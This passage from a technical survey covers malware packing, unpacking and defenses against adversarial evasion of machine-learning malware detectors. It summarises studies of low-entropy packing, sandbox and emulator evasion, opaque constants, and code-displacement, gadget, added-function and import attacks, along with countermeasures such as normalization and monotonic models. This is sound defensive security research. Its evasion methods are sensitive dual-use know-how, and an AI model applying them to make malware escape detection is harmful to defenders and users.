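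A packer can keep the entropy low without making the data any more readable. If the tool measures a whole section, adding zeros is enough. 100 KB of encrypted data has an entropy of almost 8, but adding 100 KB of zeros to the section lowers it to about 5. A tool that measures small windows would still find the encrypted part. It would not detect a substitution that replaces each byte value with another throughout the program, because this only reorders the shares p_v and leaves the entropy unchanged.

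Li and colleagues report that Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues found low-entropy packing in more than 30% of malware samples (*Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*, 2020). That share probably refers to malware with entropy below 7.0, not to all malware. Li and colleagues used 13,553 packed files from the same study, and an entropy threshold of 7.0 caught almost none of them, as expected if they were chosen for their low entropy.

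Li and colleagues' own tool, Pack-ALM, decodes the whole file as if it were code. Packed data decoded this way produces instruction sequences that no compiler would write, such as jumps to addresses outside the program. The researchers pre-trained a language model on about 236 million instructions from unpacked programs to learn what normal sequences look like, then trained it on labelled examples to sort each stretch of a file into code, ordinary data or packed data. A simple classifier uses the model's labels to decide whether the file is packed.

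The evaluation compared Pack-ALM with two signature tools, PackGenome and Detect It Easy, and with an entropy threshold of 7.0. The test files were 9,828 unpacked harmless programs, 3,776 programs packed with off-the-shelf packers, and 13,553 low-entropy malware files.

| Method | Unpacked files called packed | Ordinary packed files found | Low-entropy packed files found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack-ALM | 0.30% | 99.05% | 95.32% |
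| PackGenome | 0% | 68.96% | 3.51% |
| Detect It Easy | 0% | 87.63% | 0.96% |
| Entropy of 7.0 or more | 17.26% | 76.35% | 0.03% |

The researchers used different packers for the training and test files, so the second column of results shows how the model did on packers it had not seen. The low-entropy result is less independent, because Pack-ALM's training data included files made with low-entropy techniques from the study that supplied the test files. Those techniques also predate Pack-ALM, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform against a packer designed to produce plausible instructions.

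Pack-ALM is slower than an entropy calculation. On a fast graphics card, it needed 192 seconds for 12 million instructions, not counting the decoding. At that rate, a 1 MB file would take about 5 seconds, assuming three bytes per instruction. Pack-ALM also doesn't identify the packer. Li and colleagues suggest running a signature tool on the files it flags as packed, which would show whether a dedicated unpacker exists.

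### Dedicated unpackers and damaged headers

A dedicated unpacker reverses one packer's format without running the file. UPX includes one, which reads the compression method and data sizes from a header in the packed file. Unpacking is fast and is complete when the output matches the recorded length and checksum. The result is close to the original file, including its import table, so this method comes nearest to satisfying S(U(P(x))) = S(x).

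In *Delphi Scanner*, Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues (2026) measured how much unpacking helps a neural network that receives only the list of functions a program imports. The network detected 92.08% of 106 malicious files packed with UPX, and 97.16% of the same files after they were unpacked with the UPX tool. The researchers attribute the gap to packed files listing only the imports of the unpacking stub.

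The gap of about 5 points represents only five or six files. No whole number of files out of 106 gives the first percentage, 92.08%, but 93 out of 101 does. Five packed files may have been excluded for having too few imports to analyse, though the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If those five counted as missed, the detection rate for packed files would be 87.7%.

The test also contained no harmless packed programs. A network that flagged everything packed with UPX would have scored 100% on the packed files, so the high figure may partly reflect a bias against UPX. The UPX tool could unpack every file in the test, so the results don't cover files that malware authors have altered to prevent this.

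Such alterations are simple because the UPX tool needs the UPX header, but the stub in most packed files doesn't. Malware authors can therefore damage the header so that the tool refuses the file or reports an error, while the program still runs. An analyst can often repair the header by hand, and a normalizer could look for common kinds of damage. UPX is also open source, and Li and colleagues note that malware authors often change its stub or the first instructions. An unpacker for the standard version may then fail even if the header is intact.

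For most other packers, the defender has to find or write an unpacker and update it whenever the packer changes. This is worthwhile for widely used packers but impractical for those whose developers change them constantly, such as TrickGate, a packing service for criminals that Li and colleagues say evaded detection for more than six years.

### Emulating the file

An emulator imitates a processor and parts of Windows, so the stub can run without access to the real computer. As in the normalizer that Christodorescu and colleagues built, the emulator saves its memory when the program is about to execute code it has just written there. This rule also works on previously unseen formats, because nearly all packers have to write code into memory and then execute it.

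The rule shows when one layer of packing has ended, but the new code may be another stub. If an attacker applies three packers in a row, the emulator reaches two more stubs before the original program. It has to continue after each save, and it can't be certain that the latest layer is the last. As Aghakhani and colleagues point out, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will unpack more code. Practical emulators stop after a set time or number of instructions. A tool that detects packed data, such as Pack-ALM, could help, because a saved file that still consists largely of packed data probably has another layer.

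The rule also matches some harmless programs. Web browsers, for example, compile code while they run and then execute it, which can look like unpacking.

A stub can evade an emulator by outlasting its time limit. If the emulator runs programs 50 times slower than a real processor, a stub that spends 5 seconds on pointless calculations, which a user would hardly notice, occupies the emulator for more than 4 minutes. Stubs can also check whether they are in an emulator by calling an obscure Windows function that the emulator imitates badly. If the function returns the wrong result, the stub exits without unpacking anything. The emulator then saves no new code, so it can't distinguish the file from a program that was never packed.

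### Running the file and saving its memory

Running the file in a sandbox on a real copy of Windows avoids emulation errors. The sandbox watches for newly written code in the same way, or waits until the program starts calling Windows functions that the stub has looked up for it, then saves the program's memory to a file called a memory dump.

Running files to unpack them is the most expensive method. Suppose an operator receives a million harmless files a day and half of them are packed, the highest share Aghakhani and colleagues found in any quarter. At one minute per file, running the packed ones would take 500,000 minutes a day, or about 347 virtual machines working around the clock. Selecting files with an entropy threshold would also send 17.26% of the unpacked half, which would require another 60 machines. Pack-ALM's false matches would require only one. A better packing detector would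 therefore save some money, but dedicated unpackers for the most common packers would save much more, because most of the files in the queue are packed.

Cheng, Ming and colleagues have worked on faster unpackers that don't depend on the packer. They claim a speed-up of orders of magnitude in *Towards Paving the Way for Large-Scale Windows Malware Analysis* (2018) and deal with packers that obstruct recovery in *Obfuscation-Resilient Executable Payload Extraction From Packed Malware* (2021). Li and colleagues think such general unpackers make tools that recognize individual packers increasingly obsolete. Jiang Ming is an author of all three papers, so this assessment comes partly from someone who helped develop such unpackers. Recognizing individual packers is still useful for keeping files out of the sandbox.

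Aghakhani and colleagues list four assumptions that general unpackers tend to rely on: that the whole original program is in memory at some point, that it appears in the last layer, that the stub has finished by the time the original starts, and that everything happens in one process. Many packers violate at least one. The encrypting packer Aghakhani and colleagues built for their tests starts the original program as a new process, so an unpacker that watched only the first process would miss it. Competitors in evasion contests have also hidden malware inside new programs.

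Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues (2015) rank packers on a complexity scale that shows how much a memory dump can recover. The first two columns follow the summary by Aghakhani and colleagues.

| Type | How the packer restores the program | What a single dump can contain |
|---|---|---|
| I | One stub restores everything, then jumps to the program | The whole program, after the jump |
| II | Several stubs run one after another | The whole program, after the last stub |
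| III | The stubs loop back to earlier ones, and the program need not be in the last layer | Usually the whole program, at the jump into it |
| IV | Stub code and program code alternate, but all program code is in memory at some point | The whole program, if the dump comes at the right moment |
| V | The packer reveals one part of the program at a time | One part |
| VI | The packer reveals one fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction | One fragment |

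*WaveAtlas* reports that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found Type III packers to be the most common in malware. This is fairly good news for defenders, because these packers still have a clear jump from the stub into the program. For Types V and VI, an unpacker can repeatedly save copies of memory and combine them, but it recovers only the parts of the program that run during the test.

Packers can also be designed not to run in a sandbox. Virus Bulletin's *Custom packer defeats multiple automation systems* (2015) describes a packer that ran only on a real machine with a human user. It used several checks, including which window was in the foreground, and hid its malware from several well-known automated systems. Such checks also affected Aghakhani and colleagues' data. They labelled a file as packed if a commercial sandbox, a second system for analysing running programs or one of several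 signature tools detected packing. None of these detected packing in 5,752 malicious files. When the researchers inspected 20 of those files by hand, they found unpacking code in 18. The tools had missed it because of the files' defences against analysis.

### Programs that are never restored

Some protection tools translate a program's code instead of compressing or encrypting it. A virtualizing protector creates a new instruction set, converts the original machine code into it, and adds an interpreter that executes the new instructions one by one. The commercial products VMProtect and Themida offer this protection. The protected program never restores the original code in memory, so a memory dump contains the interpreter and the translated code, stored as data, no matter how long the unpacker waits.

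Translating the data back would require working out what every invented instruction means, and the protector can choose a different instruction set for each program. Analysts sometimes do this for an important sample, but a normalizer can't do it for every file. Protecting a whole program this way makes it much slower, so people often protect only a few sensitive functions or the stub. Themida, for example, protects its own unpacking routine this way, according to Aghakhani and colleagues. The rest of the program may still appear in memory, where a dump can recover it.

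For fully virtualized code, a static detector can only use what remains visible, such as the interpreter, the data and the Windows functions the program calls. Observing the program in a sandbox reveals more, because it still has to go through Windows to open files or connect to servers.

### What a recovered file lacks

The Windows loader normally fills in the memory address of each function listed in a program's import table. Most packers remove the table and let the stub look up the functions. A memory dump therefore contains the functions' addresses, which are valid only for that run, but not their names. Christodorescu and colleagues' unpacker didn't recover import tables. This didn't affect the virus scanners in their tests, whose signatures didn't depend on imports.

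A learned detector is more sensitive to a missing import table. More than half of EMBER's features describe imports, and these would all be zero in a dump without the table. Brahimi and colleagues' network takes only imports as input, so it would have none. An unpacker can rebuild the table by matching addresses in the dump to the positions of functions in the loaded libraries. This fails if the packer redirects calls through its own code, because the addresses then point to that code instead of the library functions.

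Unlike an ordinary file, a dump also keeps its sections at the positions and sizes they had in memory, and its data section holds the values at the moment of the dump instead of the initial ones. It may still contain remains of the stub. Its entry point may be wrong, which had already made the 2005 normalizer miss some malware. Windows also loads libraries at varying addresses, so two runs of the same file produce slightly different dumps. The normalizer must replace these addresses with fixed values to give the program a single normal form.

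The defender therefore has to retrain the detector, as after stripping, on data that includes harmless packed programs run through the same unpacker. Otherwise the detector could learn that a missing import table is a sign of malware. Dumps also need their own alarm threshold, because unpacking fails on harmless programs too, and a false-positive rate calculated over all programs could hide a high rate among the dumps.

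Li and colleagues describe half-unpacked files, which have lost their packed data but kept the stub's instructions. Signature tools recognize the stub and report such a file as packed, so a normalizer that relied on these tools would repeatedly try to unpack it. Pack-ALM looks for the packed data itself and did not report these files as packed.

### Treating packing as a sign of malware

Some files will defeat every unpacker, but flagging everything packed would also catch harmless programs. Many legitimate developers use packers, as D'Hondt, Bertrand Van Ouytsel and Legay (2023) also stress. Companies pack software to make it smaller, to protect their code from copying and to stop people from bypassing licence checks. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a study of 3 million web downloads from 2014, in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones used known packers. More than half of the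 69 packers in that study appeared in both groups.

Those shares make packing very weak evidence that a file is malicious. Suppose an operator scans a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, and that 75% of the malicious files and 50% of the harmless ones are packed. Flagging every packed file would catch 750 malicious files and raise 499,500 false alarms, so about one flagged file in 670 would be malicious. Even if only 5% of harmless files were packed, there would be about 67 false alarms for each malicious file caught.

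Commercial detectors nevertheless seem to have done something like this. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files for each packer to VirusTotal and examined verdicts from six engines that, according to their makers or VirusTotal, use machine learning on static features. The table below shows the results for UPX, with the reported figures for missed malware converted to malware flagged.

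| Engine | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 78.37% | 77.64% |
| B | 70.04% | 69.38% |
| C | 76.04% | 76.28% |
| D | 82.80% | 82.99% |
| E | 67.34% | 66.93% |
| F | 85.54% | 86.02% |

Each engine flagged harmless and malicious files packed with UPX at practically the same rate, so its verdicts did not help distinguish them. This is surprising because UPX's own free tool could have unpacked these files. Results for the other packers were similar. The engines on VirusTotal can differ from commercial products, and these results are more than seven years old, so current products may do better.

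The researchers also used Themida to pack 613 harmless programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation. More than ten antivirus engines flagged 564 of them.

Such false alarms can put harmless packed programs into training data as malware, because many researchers label files by counting how many VirusTotal engines flag them. A model trained on that data learns the same mistake. A strict labeling rule such as Anderson and Roth's should reduce the problem.

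Rules for particular packers are more accurate. Aghakhani and colleagues found 13 packers whose signatures appeared only in the malicious samples in their collection, so a file packed with one of these deserves closer inspection. But if such a rule works, malware authors can switch to a packer that legitimate companies use, and blocking that one would also affect the companies' customers.

Attackers can exploit exceptions for harmless packed software. Games are often packed to prevent cheating and copying, so a detector that is too strict will block them. In 2019, researchers found that Cylance's antivirus engine was biased towards games. They could make it accept almost any known malware by appending strings from an online game. An exception based on digital signatures is harder to abuse, but the malware Stuxnet, Flame and LockerGoga all carried valid signatures.

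Files that no unpacker can open can't be judged by static analysis alone. Malformed files can all be sent to a sandbox, but packed files are thousands of times more common, so doing the same with them isn't practical. The operator first has to remove those that dedicated unpackers can handle and those already known to be harmless. For the rest, the sandbox can record what the program does even when its original code never appears in memory, unless the program detects the sandbox and does nothing.

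## Restricting the model to code and data that affect execution

Even after stripping and unpacking, a malicious program can contain a section of harmless material that an attacker added. A normalizer that deletes only bytes listed as safe to remove keeps this section because the loader places it in memory. The normalizer can instead work out which bytes affect execution and give the detector only those.

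### Four ways to choose the bytes

The simplest rule is to keep the sections that Windows loads. The normalizer finds them through the section table, as it does when it cuts off the overlay, and discards everything else, including the headers. This removes appended data, edits to the DOS header, and gaps before the first section. Raw-byte detectors seem to work well without headers. For *Malware Makeover* (2019), Lucas, Sharif and colleagues trained two such detectors on files with the headers removed. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, MalConv detected 96.08% of malware, and AvastNet, a similar network that accepts up to 512 KB, detected 94.78%. The test was fairly easy, though, because no antivirus engine had flagged any of the harmless files, more than 40 had flagged each malicious one, and the researchers collected all the files in about two weeks.

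A stricter rule keeps only the sections that the section table marks as executable. This removes added sections of text or data, as well as junk in a program's resources. It also removes the program's own strings and usually its import table, so the detector loses useful evidence. Keeping only the section named .text would be simpler, but it would delete code from many legitimate programs. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors that analyse a program's functions, found an executable section other than .text in 9.5% of 6,867 harmless programs.

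An attacker can get around this rule by marking the added section as executable. They can also hide malicious code in a section that isn't marked, because a Windows program can make more of its memory executable while it runs. The normalizer would then delete the malicious code and keep the rest.

To avoid relying on these markings, the normalizer can trace which code the program can reach. It starts at the first instruction and notes where execution can continue. After most instructions this is simply the next one, but a conditional jump leads to two places, and a call leads to another function and usually back. The normalizer adds these addresses to its list and repeats the process:

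R₀ = {first instruction}

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ next(Rᵢ)

where next(Rᵢ) contains every address that can follow an instruction in Rᵢ. When a round adds nothing new, the list is complete. The normalizer keeps this code and any data it refers to. An added section that no instruction refers to is left out, even if it contains real code from a harmless program and has the right markings.

Some programs compute addresses as they run, for example by looking up a function in a table. The normalizer therefore needs more starting points, such as functions that Windows calls before the program's first instruction and addresses stored in the program's data. Without these, it may delete code that the program needs, but if it accepts every stored address, an attacker can protect an added section by storing its address.

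A detector that receives only code can catch most malware but may raise many false alarms. The PhantomCall researchers trained SAFE+GNN, a neural network that receives only a program's functions and the calls between them. It caught 988 of 1,000 malicious test files but also flagged 83 of 1,000 harmless ones. The method also can't handle every file. The researchers collected 14,000 malicious programs for this detector but kept only 10,000 after removing packed files and those whose functions their analysis tool couldn't extract.

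Finally, the normalizer can run the file in an emulator and keep only the bytes that the program executes, reads or writes. This removes code that the program could reach but doesn't use. But one run follows only one path through the program. Malware that waits for a certain date or a command from its operator may do nothing harmful during the test, and the normalizer would then delete its harmful code. As with unpacking, a program can also detect the emulator or outlast its time limit. Keeping all reachable code as well would avoid some of these deletions but bring back the unused code.

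Suppose an attacker adds 50 KB of harmless material to a program in different ways. The table shows which rules remove the material, assuming the program's data contains no pointers to it.

| Where the attacker puts the material | Loaded sections | Executable sections | Reachable code | Emulated run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the last section | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| In a new data section | Kept | Removed | Removed | Removed |
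| In a new section marked executable | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| In functions behind a condition that is never true | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| In functions that run but have no effect | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

### Why no tool can identify all unused code

No tool can decide for every program whether a given piece of code will run. If a block of code, B, is added to any program P so that B runs only after P finishes, a tool that could always tell whether B runs could also tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could examine every state a program can be in, but one megabyte of memory alone has 2⁸³⁸⁸⁶⁰⁸ possible states.

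The normalizer therefore has to approximate. Keeping everything that might run preserves the whole program but leaves attackers room for padding, while keeping only what it can show will run removes more padding but may delete malicious code. The approximation can be good for ordinary software because compilers don't try to hide how a program works, but attackers can make it much worse.

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) demonstrated this in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* with what they call opaque constants. An opaque constant is a value that the program's author knows in advance but that an analysis tool can't easily work out without running the program. One way to make one uses a logical formula that is always false, such as:

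(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

Whatever a and b are, one of the four parts is false. Checking this takes four attempts, but a formula with 200 variables has about 10⁶⁰ combinations of values, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. The program only has to fill in some values and evaluate the formula once, while an analysis tool would have to prove that no combination makes the formula true.

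If an attacker puts a call to added functions behind such a formula, the functions never run, but a tool that traces reachable code has to keep them. A program can also use opaque constants to compute the address of its malicious code, and a tool that follows only the addresses it can work out will miss that code. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda used opaque constants to disguise the order in which code runs and where a program keeps its data, and evaded detectors that analyse what code does.

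Not every such formula is hard to solve, and the code that evaluates it might look suspicious. An emulator can resolve opaque constants because it evaluates the formula as the real program would. To get padding past an emulator, the attacker has to use code that runs.

### Rewriting and moving instructions

Lucas and colleagues built an attack that changes a program's own instructions. It uses two methods that researchers had originally developed to protect software by giving each copy slightly different code:

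- Rewriting in place keeps the code where it is and the file the same size. It can replace an instruction with an equivalent one, such as adding −4 instead of subtracting 4. It can also change which registers (the processor's small internal stores) a function uses, or reorder instructions that don't depend on one another.
- Displacement moves some of the code to a new section and leaves a jump in its place. It fills the leftover space with instructions that cancel each other out. These instructions run, so none of the four rules would remove them.

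The attack goes through the program function by function, tries a random change and keeps it if the file moves closer to being classified as harmless. An attacker with full access to the network can calculate whether a change helps from the network's internal values, while one without that access submits each version and compares the scores.

In the main test, the researchers had full access to the two networks they had trained and a version of MalConv that Anderson and Roth had published. They attacked 100 malicious files per network, all unpacked and initially detected at a threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate. They made ten attempts per file and counted the file as vulnerable if any of them evaded detection.

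Rewriting in place succeeded on at most 52% of the files. Displacement succeeded on at least 92% of files for every network, even when it increased the file size by only 1%. With a 5% increase, it failed on just one file for one of the networks. The counting method favours the attacker, but a real attacker could also try ten times. The researchers also evaded some commercial antivirus products, succeeding 85% of the time in some cases.

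They also tested earlier attacks that add bytes to parts of the file that don't run, and confirmed that removing those bytes before classification stops the attacks. Their own attack needs a different defence because it changes code the program uses.

### A standard order and random masking

Lucas and colleagues tried several defences, including rewriting code to a standard order and masking random instructions.

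Rewriting code into a standard form defends against in-place rewriting. The normalizer makes the same kinds of changes as the attacker but always picks the version whose bytes come first in dictionary order. As with interchangeable library functions, this can reduce a huge number of versions to one.

This works only if the normalizer knows every rule the attacker uses and always reaches the same result. Wang and colleagues' normalizer for programmers' code shows that this can fail when a tool works toward the result in small improvements. A standard order also doesn't reverse displacement, so the moved code and the filler stay in place.

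Masking replaces randomly chosen instructions with blanks before the detector classifies the file. The defender doesn't need to recognize an edit, so masking can also be used against displacement. The attack misleads the network through the combined effect of many small changes, and masking hides some of them. It also hides some of the program's real instructions, so too much masking would make ordinary malware harder to detect. Unlike a normalizer, masking doesn't guarantee that two versions of a program get the same verdict.

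Some of the defences that Lucas and colleagues tried stopped more than 80% of their evasion attempts, but only for particular versions of the attack. None neutralized the most effective version, and the researchers expect that attackers who know the defences could get around them.

The normalizer that Christodorescu and colleagues built in 2005 may be a better starting point against displacement, because it already undoes code reordering and uses a prover to find junk instructions. But Lucas and colleagues warn that attackers can disguise these instructions. For example, an attacker could use opaque constants to write instructions that have no effect but that the prover can't identify as junk.

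### Code that carries a payload in WebAssembly programs

*Madvex* (Loose, Mächtle et al., 2023) tested a similar idea on WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. Some websites use WebAssembly for cryptojacking, which means secretly mining cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. The target was MINOS, a detector that converts a program's bytes into a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale image and classifies it with a neural network.

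The researchers inserted small groups of instructions, which they call gadgets, throughout the program's code. The simplest gadget loads an eight-byte number and immediately discards it. This has no effect on the program, but the attacker can choose the bytes to mislead the detector. With 20 gadgets per 1,000 instructions, at least 70% of the malicious programs evaded detection. With as many gadgets but without specially chosen bytes, at most 20% did.

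The optimizer wasm-opt, which makes WebAssembly programs smaller and faster, removes the simple gadget. In effect it is a normalizer, although it wasn't designed as one. The researchers therefore built another gadget that uses the number in a loop. The loop always stops after one pass, but wasm-opt can't detect this even at its most aggressive setting, so the gadget works much like an opaque constant. It takes up 32 bytes instead of 10 and slows the program a little more with each copy. It evaded the detector about as well as the simple one.

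The researchers had a small malware collection, with 34 programs from an existing data set and ten found by searching a list of a million popular websites. They made more versions with an automatic rewriting tool. The original MINOS isn't public, so they attacked a copy that other researchers had trained. The experiment shows that a normalizer can remove the simplest gadgets and miss a slightly more complicated version, but it doesn't show how well the gadgets would work in Windows programs.

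Loose and colleagues point out that MINOS doesn't include the optimizer because it would slow detection. MINOS takes about 26 milliseconds per program, so it can warn users before a program starts. Analysing all of a program's code takes longer, so an operator might have to reserve it for suspicious files.

### Functions that run but do nothing

PhantomCall targets detectors that use a program's call graph, a record of which functions call which others. It redirects one of the program's calls so that the program makes the original call, calls some added functions, and then continues as before. The added functions restore anything they change before they finish.

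The researchers tested the attack on three detectors: MalConv, SAFE+GNN and MalGraph, which combines the call graph with the structure of each function. For each detector, they used 32-bit malware from 2025 that the detector had flagged, that wasn't packed, and that had at least one call they could redirect. The attacker could submit files and receive a score but had no other access to the detector.

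The table gives the results for the simplest of the three search methods. To see whether the malware still worked, the researchers ran a sample of evasive files in a sandbox and compared the Windows functions these files called with those the originals called.

| Detector | Evaded at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Evaded at a 1% false-positive rate | Evasive files that kept their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
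| MalConv | 100% | 98.31% | 86–87% |
| MalGraph | 96.81% | 96.94% | 90–93% |
| SAFE+GNN | 97.40% | 85.00% | 94–97% |

Of the 1,706 files tested in the sandbox, 147 failed. For MalConv and MalGraph, the main reason was that the malware read data from its overlay, which had moved when the researchers added a section. This supports Mertens's warning about cutting off overlays.

Against MalConv and MalGraph, changing one call was enough for 65% to 80% of the evasive files, and the median file grew by less than 0.5%. Evading SAFE+GNN required far larger changes. The researchers added 2,500 to 3,500 tiny functions at each redirected call, and the median file grew by 16.5% at a 1% false-positive rate.

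Evading SAFE+GNN takes so many added functions because the model averages its descriptions of all the functions in a program. Added functions therefore dilute the original ones, just as appended bytes dilute the original bytes in EMBER's histogram. If a program has 1,000 functions, adding 3,000 gives the added functions three quarters of the weight. The added functions were essential here, since MalGuise, an earlier attack that redirects calls without adding functions, succeeded less than 2% of the time against SAFE+GNN.

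The added functions are reachable and run, so all four rules keep them. A normalizer could still find functions that take no input, call nothing else, and leave registers and memory unchanged, and remove them along with the calls to them. This should work on the functions the researchers used, which are short and simple. It would be harder if attackers made the functions more complicated or used opaque constants to hide that they do nothing.

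The researchers tested simpler rules instead. Flagging any program with an executable section other than .text caught every modified file, but also 9.5% of harmless programs. A narrower rule, which also required that no function in such a section call another function, caught 99.9% of the modified files and flagged only 0.1% of harmless programs. When the researchers made some of the added functions call each other, the rule caught only 10.5%, but the attack's success rate against SAFE+GNN at a 1% false-positive rate also fell from 85.0% to 50.7%.

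### Imports that the program never uses

Attackers can also mislead a detector by adding functions to a program's import list. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, tested this on a detector whose only input is that list. They trained it on malware and five kinds of harmless software, such as office programs and security tools, and it recognized 87.5% of malware.

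The researchers then trained a neural network to choose imports that would make each malicious file resemble one of the harmless categories. The attacker knows which features the detector uses and has similar training data, but doesn't know the detector's internal values. Adding 20 imports reduced the share of malware detected to 30%, and adding 50 reduced it to 5%. Adding 20 randomly chosen imports had almost no effect.

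These averages come from 20 repetitions, each testing only about 100 malicious files, and the results varied considerably. With 20 added imports, the standard deviation was 18 percentage points. The detector also picks the most likely of six categories instead of using a threshold set for a low false-positive rate, so the results aren't comparable with those for PhantomCall.

Most of the experiment in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* changed lists of features, not programs. The paper points out that a real evasive file must remain a valid PE file, run, and do what the malware was meant to do. Dautartas and colleagues therefore also modified ten real files, adding 50 imports to each in a way designed to keep the original calls working. On VirusTotal, the average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71.

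The imports may not have caused all of this drop. The researchers also had to rebuild the import table and add two sections to each file, and either change could have affected the engines. A version with the same changes but no extra imports would have separated these effects.

A normalizer that traces reachable code could keep only the imports that code uses, but it might also remove imports the program reaches through addresses computed at run time. Attackers could respond by adding code that calls the imports they add but does nothing important. The PhantomCall researchers suggest adding calls to ordinary Windows functions as a next step for their attack, which would combine the two methods.

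### Which edits an attacker can reuse

Four of the studies compare a new search for each file with a more fixed method. Lucas and colleagues made 200 random variants of each file, and Loose and colleagues inserted their gadgets without choosing the numbers. The PhantomCall researchers tried their attack without searching for the best added instructions. Dautartas and colleagues used a fixed list of the most common imports for each kind of harmless software.

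| Edit | Detector | Evaded with little or no search | Evaded with a search for each file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or moved instructions | Three raw-byte networks | 4% or less | 92% or more (moved instructions) |
| Gadgets in WebAssembly code | MINOS | 20% or less | 70% or more |
| Added functions | MalConv, 1% false-positive rate | 38% | 99% |
| Added functions | MalGraph, 1% false-positive rate | 42% | 94% |
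| 20 added imports | Imports-only detector | 21% | 66% |

The percentages for imports are the share of originally detected malware that the detector missed after the change. The comparison for rewritten and moved instructions isn't quite fair, because the researchers set a lower alarm threshold for the random variants, which made evasion harder.

Random changes to existing code therefore work poorly as a reusable transformation, at least against these three networks. Added functions and imports are a greater threat. Even without a search, added functions got about four in ten files past MalConv and MalGraph. Fixed lists of 50 imports reduced detection from 87.5% to 49.5%, and an attacker could prepare one list for each of the five categories and use it on any file.

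The gadgets in WebAssembly programs can also become a reusable transformation if the attacker adds enough of them. Once the added code made programs about 1.5 times as large, many evaded MINOS even without chosen numbers. This was probably because MINOS shrinks every program to an image of the same size, so larger programs lose more detail.

Attackers can automate attacks that need a separate search for each file. On a server with three graphics cards, PhantomCall produced an evasive file about every 15 seconds for MalConv, every 2 minutes for MalGraph, and every 7 minutes for SAFE+GNN, at a 1% false-positive rate and not counting failed attempts. These searches need the detector's score for each version, and an operator might notice so many submissions. Loose and colleagues avoided this by training their own copy of the detector and searching against it, which took less than 100 seconds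 per program. The network that chooses imports also doesn't need to query the real detector once trained. Language models that write code could make new versions of a program even easier to produce.

The attack on SAFE+GNN comes closest to a fixed recipe. The content of the added functions matters little, so the attacker can keep adding functions built from a few simple patterns until the detector's score is low enough. This attack was also the easiest to counter by retraining. After the researchers trained each detector further on 300 modified malicious files and 300 harmless ones, the attack success rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 85.0% to 26.3% for SAFE+GNN, but only from 99.9% to 81.0% for MalConv and from 97.1% to 82.7% for MalGraph. A detector can learn to recognize additions that look much the same in every file, but this is harder when the attacker chooses different ones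 each time.

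## Limiting the influence of content that cannot be removed

A normalizer that strips a file, unpacks it and traces its reachable code still passes some added content to the detector, such as a section that the program might use or functions that run but have no effect. A defender can't safely delete this content but can limit how far it lowers the malware score. Adding content never lowers a monotonic model's score. Chunk voting classifies pieces of the file separately, so the size of the added content limits how many votes it gets. Random deletion classifies many copies of the file, each shortened by removing random parts, and uses the majority result.

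These methods come with a certificate, a proof that no edit of a stated kind and size can make the detector pass malware it had flagged. The proof does not cover malware that the detector misses before the edit. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of files that the detector classifies correctly and for which the proof holds.

### Models in which additions can only raise the score

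A monotonic model's score can't fall when a feature's value rises. Suppose a detector gives a program 3 points for importing a function that encrypts files, 2 for one that deletes backups, and −1 for each one that draws menus, and raises an alarm at 4 points. Ransomware with the first two imports scores 5, but if its author adds two menu functions, it scores 3 and passes. A monotonic detector can't give negative points, so the ransomware would still score at least 5 whatever its author added.

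The drawback is that signs of harmlessness no longer count. A legitimate backup program might import the suspicious functions as well as 20 menu functions. It used to score −15, but without negative points it scores 5, the same as the ransomware. The defender must either accept the false alarm or raise the threshold and miss the ransomware.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, show that a guarantee follows from two conditions. If φ(x) is the list of features of a file x and f is the model's score, every edit x → z must leave each feature unchanged or raise it, and f must never fall when features rise. Then

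φ(x) ≤ φ(z), and so f(φ(x)) ≤ f(φ(z))

A monotonic detector keeps a flagged file flagged after any number of edits that only increase its feature values, however large. Every robust detector is provably equivalent to a monotonic model on suitably transformed features. In principle, then, requiring monotonicity excludes no robust detector, but the defender has to find the right features.

EMBER's histograms violate the condition on features because they record each byte value's share of the total, and adding bytes lowers some of those shares. Adding bytes would not lower plain counts.

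Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that an attacker without the malware's source code can't easily reduce, such as the number of sections or imported functions, and compared them with EMBER's features. They trained ordinary and monotonic models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless files. They then ran eight automatic attacks on 200 malicious files that the model had detected, allowing a minute per attack. The table gives the area under the curve and the share of these files that the model still detected under every attack.

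| Features and model | Area, ordinary | Area, monotonic | Withstood, ordinary | Withstood, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, decision trees | 97.5% | 92.7% | 75.0% | 73.5% |
| EMBER, neural network | 91.6% | 87.4% | 82.0% | 71.5% |
| 40 features, decision trees | 92.3% | 76.2% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 40 features, neural network | 89.9% | 69.0% | 100% | 100% |

On EMBER's features, a monotonic model was less accurate than an ordinary one and no more robust. On the 40 features, the ordinary models were already nearly impossible to evade, so most of the practical benefit came from the choice of features. The monotonic constraint added provable robustness to untested additions, but it lowered the area under the curve by 16 to 21 points.

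Their other method, ERDALT, learns, from examples of attacks, combinations of features that those attacks never lower. If an attacker replaces the function CreateFile with CreateFileEx, one count falls and the other rises, but their sum stays the same. Wang and colleagues' normalizer merged equivalent functions for the same reason, but it used a list instead of learning from examples. ERDALT reached an area under the curve of 93.0% on EMBER's features and withstood attacks on 96.0% of files. Its proof assumes that edits can change the features in only finitely many ways and that the training data includes all of them. Histograms fit this assumption poorly, because adding the same bytes changes a share by an amount that depends on the file's size.

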